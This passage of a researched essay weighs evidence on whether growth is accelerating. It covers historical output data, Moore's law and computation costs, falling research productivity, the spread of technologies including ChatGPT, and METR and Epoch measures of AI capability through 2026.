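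Christiano did not think this favoured jumps. Removing unreliable data leaves people with their prior beliefs, and he considers continuous acceleration with random variation simpler than three separate exponentials. He also argued that growth rose continuously after 1500, when the data are best, and that three exponentials fit this pattern badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same. The start of that period is also unusual because potatoes and maize spread from the Americas, and many historians credit these crops with a large rise in population elsewhere.

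Some archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more behind. These records show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, often around the beginning of intensive agriculture. Garfinkel considers them weak evidence against smooth hyperbolic growth, but thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that they are nearly worthless for this purpose. Christiano distrusts them because changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind.

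Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. Replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether B equals 1, when any value above zero produces acceleration and a singularity date. He also pointed out that growth in jumps could still lead to a singularity. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every few days, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. But he found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

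Roodman is right about B, but the interval Garfinkel gives also includes zero, so Garfinkel's objection to the early data stands. Only one acceleration is well established in these series, between about 1500 and the mid-twentieth century. It is compatible with hyperbolic growth, a jump between growth modes, or a one-time transition.

### Steady growth per person in the United States

Growth in countries close to the technological frontier has not accelerated for a long time. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown exponentially since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, and the rate has been very steady apart from wars and depressions. At that rate, income doubles about every 41 years and rises roughly 29-fold in two centuries.

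World output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, the world growth rate should have risen more than 12-fold. It did rise, but partly because population grew faster for much of the period and partly because more countries industrialised. Poor countries can grow very quickly by adopting existing technology, as Japan did, and they slow down as they catch up. Their growth raises the world growth rate even if invention at the frontier is no faster than before.

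Growth in total output has slowed in the United States. Population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Adding the long-run growth in output per person, 1.7% a year, gives total growth of about 4.6% a year in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s, although the economy had become hundreds of times larger.

Economists have no simple explanation for such steady growth per person. The economist Charles Jones proposes that it ultimately comes from population growth. If population growth makes the number of researchers grow at a constant rate, and ideas become harder to find as technology advances, the two effects can balance and produce constant growth. Roodman objects that American population growth fell by three quarters while income per person kept growing at the same rate.

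The number of researchers has grown faster than the population, which may have offset a fall in what each of them achieves. American inventors also use ideas from abroad, so the population of one country may be the wrong one to count. Both factors make Jones's account more plausible, but neither explains why the offset was close enough to leave the rate almost the same in 1850 and 2000.

For this reason, Roodman allows that the steady period may be temporary. Growth might return to the accelerating curve or be in the early stages of a long slowdown. The 1.7% average fits both, as well as Hanson's idea of a stable mode between jumps. Without a theory of why the rate has been constant, the main reason to expect it to stay constant is that it has done so until now.

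## Computer chips: steady doubling and rising research effort

Computer chips have improved exponentially for half a century. American output per person has also grown exponentially, but far more slowly. Economists have figures on the research that went into chips, so they can examine why the growth rate stayed constant. Machine learning runs on chips, so progress in chips affects AI directly.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, has held up well. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of November 2000, so the number doubled about every two years for 29 years. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced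 in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. If we count only one piece, the doubling time since 2000 is about 2.1 years, though each piece is several times larger than a Pentium 4.

Moore's law describes exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, at a steady rate rather than a rising one. Computation per dollar is a better measure of what a buyer gets. It can grow faster than the transistor count if engineers make better use of each transistor, or slower if the extra transistors are expensive or hard to keep in use.

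### The cost of computation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing power in units roughly equal to the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He relied mainly on addition speed for early machines and on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for later ones. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding running costs.

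The table converts his estimates into ordinary yearly percentages and halving times.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Cost halved every |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Computation became about seven trillion times cheaper over the whole period, almost entirely after 1945. The fall in cost before then is too small to distinguish from zero with this method. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

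Nordhaus warns that estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. This hardly affects the break in the 1940s, because after 1945 costs fell by that much every two and a half years. To check whether linking so many different measures had distorted the total, he compared his index with a direct test of addition and multiplication. The results for a Dell computer were very close, at 410 billion times the speed of hand calculation on the index and 470 billion times in the test.

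Growth rates over short periods are less reliable. Two benchmarks applied to the same 30 computers in 1998–1999 gave improvements of 27% and 46% a year, and nobody could explain the difference.

The growth rate clearly rose in the 1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, and again in the mid-1980s. It fell for three decades in between. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Part of it may come from a change in his sample, since the typical computer of the 1980s had half as much fast memory as that of the 1970s. The fastest progress came within one family of technology, microprocessors descended from Intel's 1971 chip, rather than from a switch to a new one.

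### Whether the doubling times kept shrinking

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested for acceleration more formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series: how much information a device can store in a given volume, how much a cable can carry and how fast a machine can calculate, plus a version of each per dollar. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-setting devices, so weaker ones don't lower the trend.

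They compared a simple exponential and a hyperbola with two other curves. A two-piece exponential has one constant doubling time up to some date and another after it. A double exponential, which Kurzweil proposed, has a growth rate that grows exponentially but never becomes infinite.

The simple exponential was never the best fit in the six cases. The two-piece exponential scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five of them, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but the differences were too small to show which was right. Nagy and colleagues considered the singularity dates too uncertain to be useful for timing anything.

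The result depends heavily on joining different technologies. The series for calculation speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and single transistors to modern chips. If costs barely moved for a century and then halved every year or two, a curve that bends upward will fit better than a straight line, even if growth was steady both before and after the break. The sixth series starts later and also bends upward, so the nineteenth-century machines may not be the only reason for the bend. But the joined series does not establish that progress accelerated within the age of chips.

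Nagy and colleagues prefer not to treat the break as a one-time revolution because, they argue, a model that allows two trends could also allow a third. That is a good argument against extrapolating the second trend forever, but it doesn't make the hyperbola any more likely.

The investor Steve Jurvetson argues for a single long curve in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). Like Kurzweil, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he says wars and depressions had no lasting effect on the overall trend. He also describes a feedback loop in which engineers use computers to design better computers. This loop is real, since nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. His claim about wars fits poorly with Nordhaus's data, though, because the largest break in the series came during the Second World War, when governments were paying for fast calculation.

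### Prices since 2006 and the cost of AI chips

Growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, slowed sharply soon after Nordhaus's series ended, although he had seen "no slackening of innovation" up to that point. Clock speed had been rising by about 32% a year and stood at 1.8 billion in the median machine of 2000–2006. If that growth had continued, computers would now run at around a trillion steps per second, but the fastest desktop processors run at about six billion.

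The cause was heat. Smaller transistors had always needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. In the mid-2000s the voltage could not fall much further, because very small transistors leak current. Manufacturers then used the extra transistors to build several processors on one chip. This helps only with work that can run in parallel, such as training a neural network.

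Prices for AI chips are harder to track because Nvidia, the main supplier, does not publish a price list. Its A100 chip of 2020 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000. The B200, in wide use by 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion and sold for roughly $30,000 to $40,000. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.6 in about four and a half years, doubling roughly every two and a half to five years. That is much slower than in the last two decades Nordhaus studied. Prices also include Nvidia's large profit margin, so the cost of producing a given amount of computation may have fallen faster.

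AI developers have gained more by using shorter numbers. Halving the length roughly doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second, so going from 16 bits to 4 gives another factor of four. Including this gain, operations per dollar doubled every 1.2 to 1.6 years, close to the old pace. But a 4-bit operation is much less precise than a 16-bit one, and only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit long.

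None of these figures shows a rising growth rate for chips. The computing power used to train AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved, mainly because developers buy far more chips.

### Research effort behind Moore's law

Chip density kept doubling every two years instead of speeding up, which is surprising if engineers use better computers to design the next ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation: keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

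They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. For chips, they added up the spending of the main manufacturers and equipment suppliers, and used patents to estimate how much of a diversified company's research concerned semiconductors.

Their argument rests on a simple equation, often called the idea equation:

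growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the rate of improvement per researcher. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If it falls, the number of researchers has to rise to maintain the same growth rate.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and that research productivity halves every ten years.

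| Year | Researchers needed for 10% growth | Growth with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 8,000 | 1.25% |
| 40 | 16,000 | 0.6% |

This is close to what happened with chips, where research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that it also fell in every other area they examined.

| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity | Halves about every |
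|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% | 14 years |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | similar to crops | 14 years |
| US companies, on average | about 10% | 7 years |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% | 14 years |

For the whole economy, they measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while this growth slowed a little, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, despite a slight recovery in the 1990s. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the individual companies in the sample.

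The chip figures also give a rough value for φ, the exponent in the general growth formula. Density doubled about 21 times while effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. For a fixed number of researchers, φ would be about −0.2, meaning each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. The first would take two years and the eleventh about eight. The researchers' computers kept improving over this period, but any help they gave was not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

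The number of researchers rose by almost exactly enough to keep the doubling time constant, at least partly because the industry planned it. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps that set targets for future chips. A company that fell behind risked losing its customers, so companies had good reason to spend whatever the next step required. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate by Jurvetson that the cost of a chip plant also doubles every three years, or rises about tenfold in a decade. Moore's law could hold only as long as the market grew enough to pay for these rising costs.

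### Objections to the finding

Critics object that chip density is a poor measure of what chip researchers achieve. Researchers also make chips faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient, and they design many more kinds of chip than they did in 1971. Nordhaus's data support this objection, because between 1982 and 2001 computer performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implied.

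However, only a very large error would change the conclusion. If density understated true progress by the same proportion throughout, research productivity would be higher in every year but would still have fallen by a factor of 18. For productivity to have stayed constant, true progress would have had to speed up from doubling every two years to doubling about every six weeks.

The figures for research effort are also imperfect. If the early data missed half the relevant research, such as work in the laboratories of large companies, then effort rose only ninefold, which would still mean a large fall in research productivity. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, notes that a later study by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

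Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* accepts the data but questions why the next doubling should be as easy as the first when chips had already become, by its count, tens of millions of times as dense. In absolute terms, research productivity rose. On the figures above, a researcher in the 2010s added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per unit of area each year as one in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their standard, exponential growth, is the right one for judging acceleration, and even a constant growth rate took ever more effort.

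Another objection is that research productivity might fall within every product but stay constant overall, because researchers can move on to new products. Steam power gave way to electricity, for example, and electricity made semiconductors possible. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity should then be constant across the whole economy, but it has fallen by a factor of 41.

Some growth theorists counter that total research effort can rise even if research on any one product is as productive as ever, because a larger economy has more products and each needs its own researchers. The studies of chips and crops are meant to test this, and they also find a decline in research productivity. Together with the economy-wide evidence, they make constant research productivity unlikely. But long data series exist mainly for mature products, so these studies may miss the early years of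 a new field, when improvements are easier to find. AI research could still be in such a period.

### Falling research productivity with accelerating output

Roodman, who models world output as accelerating, thinks falling research productivity conflicts with accelerating growth less than it seems to. If a larger economy pays for more research, the number of researchers can rise faster than their productivity falls, and growth then speeds up. His model can produce accelerating output even while the returns to investing in technology decline.

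The margin between steady and accelerating progress can be narrow. Each doubling of chip density required about 15% more researchers and brought about 15% more, so the doubling time stayed constant. If each doubling had brought 30% more researchers, the doubling time would have shrunk by about 12% each time. Progress can therefore accelerate even as research productivity falls, but only if the supply of researchers grows fast enough. People alone cannot sustain that growth forever, but AI systems might.

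Cheaper computation has not accelerated the wider economy so far. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the mid-twentieth century and 2005. Over the same period, output per person kept growing at roughly its old rate. One reason is that computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Another is that as computation gets cheaper, people use it for less valuable tasks that were not worth doing before.

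### How far technology trends can be extrapolated

Even a trend that has lasted for decades can change, so a forecast needs a realistic margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated one from the records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Starting from past dates, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

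They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost, so forecast errors build up over time. Part of the error also comes from not knowing the usual percentage exactly, and this part grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data. Their formula predicts a further fall of about 150-fold in ten years, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Prices will almost certainly keep falling, but the time they take to halve could be anything from one year to more than two and a half. Prices of most chemicals fell by only 2 to 10% a year and were much more predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that, in general, the faster a technology improved, the less regular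 its progress was.

Their results also test whether growth rates usually rose. If they had, forecasts based on past rates would have been too pessimistic. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years, and over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted. Forecasts also improved when they used up to 16 years of past data instead of only a few. If growth rates had been rising steadily, the older data would have tended to make the forecasts worse.

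The test is limited because many of the series are only 15 to 20 years long and more than half of the technologies are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. But these choices would not obviously hide acceleration, and the sample is much broader than a list of famous inventions.

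A forecast also depends on what one thinks drives the trend. Under Moore's law, as applied to costs, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that the two laws fit past data equally well. They make the same prediction when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

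Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If AI companies order enough chips that total production doubles in less and less time, costs should fall faster under Wright's law and at the usual rate under Moore's. If orders level off, Wright's law implies that progress will slow.

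## How fast inventions spread, from the telephone to ChatGPT

Under Wright's law, a technology gets cheaper faster if people take it up faster. Many writers also treat fast uptake itself as evidence of acceleration, comparing how many years each invention took to reach 50 million users. Interactive Schools' *50 million users* gives 75 years for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television and four for the World Wide Web. Newer comparisons add OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days of its release in November 2022.

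Such lists measure how quickly people start using an invention, not how quickly the invention improves. They also measure the first of these badly.

### Where the 50 million figures come from

Hannemyr (2003), in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, looked for the origin of the sequence 38, 13 and 4. He found the same numbers applied to the United States, to Asia and to the whole world, and credited to more than a dozen people. The earliest source he found was a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The graph dated the start of radio to 1922 and showed about 50 million American users in 1960, only 28% of the population, though almost every American home had a radio by then.

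In 1998 the US Department of Commerce took its radio and television figures from the graph and added a figure of four years for the Internet, counting from 1993, when an easy-to-use web browser appeared. The famous comparison uses worldwide estimates of Internet users but counts only American radio listeners.

Hannemyr used household surveys to count American users again, and dated each technology from when it first became available to the public in roughly its modern form. The last column of the table shows his figures divided by the US population.

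| Technology | Start | Users after 5 years | Users after 10 years | Share of population after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 0.6 million | 0.9 million | 1.5% |
| Radio | 1920 | 17 million | 56 million | 46% |
| Television | 1945 | 16 million | 80 million | 48% |
| Internet | 1989 | 6 million | 79 million | 28% |

On this count the Internet spread more slowly than radio or television. Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million users. But the United States had fewer than 50 million people in 1878, so even a telephone in every home would not have meant 50 million users.

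Hannemyr's start dates are a matter of judgement. Television's spread looks fast partly because he leaves out the experiments and the war years before 1945, and the Internet's would look much faster if he had counted from 1993. He also counts everyone in a household as a user, which he thinks exaggerates the spread of the Internet and the telephone most.

### Population, existing networks and the meaning of "user"

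Reaching a fixed number of users gets easier as the population grows. Fifty million people were about 3% of the world's population in 1900 and are about 0.6% now.

The World Economic Forum's *How long does it take to hit 50 million users* (2018) says digital products spread quickly because copying software costs almost nothing and many services become more useful as more people join. Another reason is that digital products run on networks that others have already built. Telephone companies had to string wires to each house, whereas ChatGPT was free to try and worked on phones and computers that people already owned. Its launch is therefore more like the opening of a new radio station than the invention of radio.

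The definition of a user often changes within a single list. GlobeChart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies* gives the time to reach half of US households for the telephone (71 years), television (26) and smartphones (8). For generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), it gives the time to reach 100 million users (two months). The two-month figure began as an outside estimate of monthly visitors to ChatGPT. OpenAI first announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch.

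Household shares at least account for differences in population. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) reports how long technologies took to spread from about 10% to 90% of US households: 74 years for the car, 66 for the telephone, 54 for the stove and 19 for colour television. The figures come from Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026), which combines more than a dozen sources. The trend may well be real, but colour television had an advantage because most buyers already had a black-and-white set and lived within reach of a station. The comparison also excludes technologies that never reach 90%, such as the dishwasher.

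### Adoption lags in 166 countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides better evidence. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimates that a country adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded when a technology arrived in most countries, so the two economists inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. Use of a new technology usually grows very fast at first and then settles at a steady rate. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but has settled in another, the first country probably started later. The economists adjusted for differences in income and used the American growth curve as the standard. They estimated that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are 25 to 171 years after the first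 American steamboat patent in 1788.

The method worked for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs with enough data. In the working version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that a technology invented ten years later had an average adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever.

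Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They describe the lag as shrinking by about 1% for each year later that a technology appeared, which halves it every 65 years. The speed at which technologies reach new countries has therefore grown exponentially at a constant rate, far more slowly than chips have improved.

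Part of the decline arises because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years, and countries that adopted it after 2003 are missing. But the cutoff cannot explain the decline among earlier technologies. Passenger aviation had a century to show long lags, and Comin and Mestieri still put its average lag at 26 years, compared with 73 for passenger railways.

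*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added newer technologies and data up to 2023. The table gives some of its estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
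| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power took longer to arrive after its invention than the telephone did, even though Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell 78 years after Bell invented the telephone. Some of these lags depend heavily on which date is used as the start. The researchers date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but drivers could already buy electric cars in the 1890s.

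Fink and colleagues find what looks like acceleration. The lag falls by 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% among later ones. But the later group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of mobile network that operators could often install on the same masts. The data also include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. This evidence is too narrow to support a claim about technology in general.

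### Early arrival and wide use

A technology can arrive early in a country and still be rare there. Comin and Mestieri measured how intensively countries used each technology after it arrived, and found that average use outside the West was 47% of the Western average.

Lags fell faster outside the West, so poorer countries began to get new technologies almost as soon as richer ones. But the gap in how intensively they used those technologies widened. Non-Western countries used spinning machinery, which dates from 1779, at about 83% of the Western intensity, and cars at only 27%. The two economists calculate that these patterns of arrival and use account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the West and the rest of the world from 1820 to 2000.

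Most headline figures about AI count the people who have tried a product, which is closer to measuring whether the technology has arrived than how much people use it.

### AI users and firms by 2026

OpenAI has announced the following figures for people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
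| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |

The first doubling took about ten months, the second six, and the third between seven and eight. Growth then slowed to 12.5% in almost five months, and at that pace the next doubling would take more than two years. This slowdown resembles the middle of a logistic curve, although one slow period could be temporary.

The best comparison with earlier technologies comes from a survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Nearly 40% had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, according to The Harvard Gazette (2024). The Internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer after three. Deming was cautious, telling The Harvard Crimson (2024) that generative AI was "on the same scale" as the other two in early adoption.

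His caution seems right. The Decoder notes that computers and Internet access cost more than generative AI and needed more equipment. The comparison also counts the Internet's spread from the mid-1990s. Counted from 1989, Hannemyr's start date, the Internet had reached only about 2% of Americans after five years. If we count generative AI from a similarly early point, the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 model to developers in 2020, it took four years to reach 40%.

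Later surveys give different estimates of how many people use AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at 62% in May 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults of all ages in February 2026, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 49% use chatbots. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports that 64% had used some AI tool in the past month.

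Frequent use is much rarer. The Stanford lab finds that nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, which would be roughly 15% of adults. In 2024, Bick and his colleagues estimated that workers used it in 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

The main American series on AI adoption by firms is the Census Bureau's business survey. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which also covers tasks such as marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%. Because of the new wording, a chart joining the two series would show adoption nearly doubling within weeks. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a doubling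 time of a little over two years.

### AI as a normal technology

The gap between trying a technology and reorganising work around it is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two Princeton computer scientists distinguish three stages: invention of a method, innovation (turning it into a useful product) and diffusion through society. In Jotwell's example from legal work, a new language model is an invention, a legal-research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when many law firms adopt the tool.

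Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for about 40 years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect safety requirements to slow this stage further in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous.

Radiology fits their view so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is only one hospital, and it is expanding, so the example doesn't settle the question, but it shows that heavy use of AI doesn't always replace the people who do the job.

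The best reply is that AI might help with its own adoption. A capable enough AI system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, learn the company's procedures and answer employees' questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If the system could take over a whole job done at a computer, the employer might not have to reorganise much. There is still little evidence for this, since adoption by firms is rising steadily rather than explosively, but firms have had only the systems of the past few years to adopt.

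Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, invention could still accelerate. AI developers can use a new system in their own research on the day they finish training it, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's effect on the economy but would not necessarily delay the next model.

### What fast adoption can do for capability

Fast adoption isn't evidence of accelerating capability either. ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days, while its model and capability stayed essentially the same.

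Adoption can still affect later progress, most obviously by bringing in money. AI Frontier, citing OpenAI, reports about 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026. If each paid the standard $20 a month, that would be $12 billion a year towards chips and researchers. Users also expose failures that developers did not anticipate, and their requests show which improvements people want.

As with chips, the extra money and information would make capability accelerate only if they grew faster than the difficulty of further improvement. The number of users is also limited, so eventually the extra money would have to come from selling more to each user. And a technology can spread quickly without improving much, as the printing press did after Gutenberg.

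## Measured AI capability from 2019 to 2026

AI capability has grown exponentially on two widely used measures, and the growth rate on both rose around 2024. It is much less clear whether the rate has kept rising since. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

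### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for any task length.

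Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. Its odds are 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task, 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a four-hour task. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than ten minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system can work alone, according to a METR note (2026) by one of the measure's main authors. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours, and often less for someone who knows the code.

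### From seven months to about four

Kwa, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling times (METR 2026).

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
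|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged set has no results for models from before 2023, so METR used the old estimates for those.

Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot.

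In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated its time horizon estimates, more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to roughly 94.

A bigger problem is that the tasks can no longer reliably measure the best systems. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

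The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. It quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Still, progress now looks faster than the 2019–2025 trend, which would have put the horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours. By May, METR had measured a model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with most of the year still to come.

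METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track AI progress over many years, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later ones score close to 100% on easy tests. Epoch addresses this by jointly estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

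Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful, because its zero point is arbitrary. A model at 150 is not 20% better than one at 125. Epoch scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, o1 (December 2024) at about 142, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch uses data up to December 2025 and finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of eight. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The Russian technology site ixbt reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

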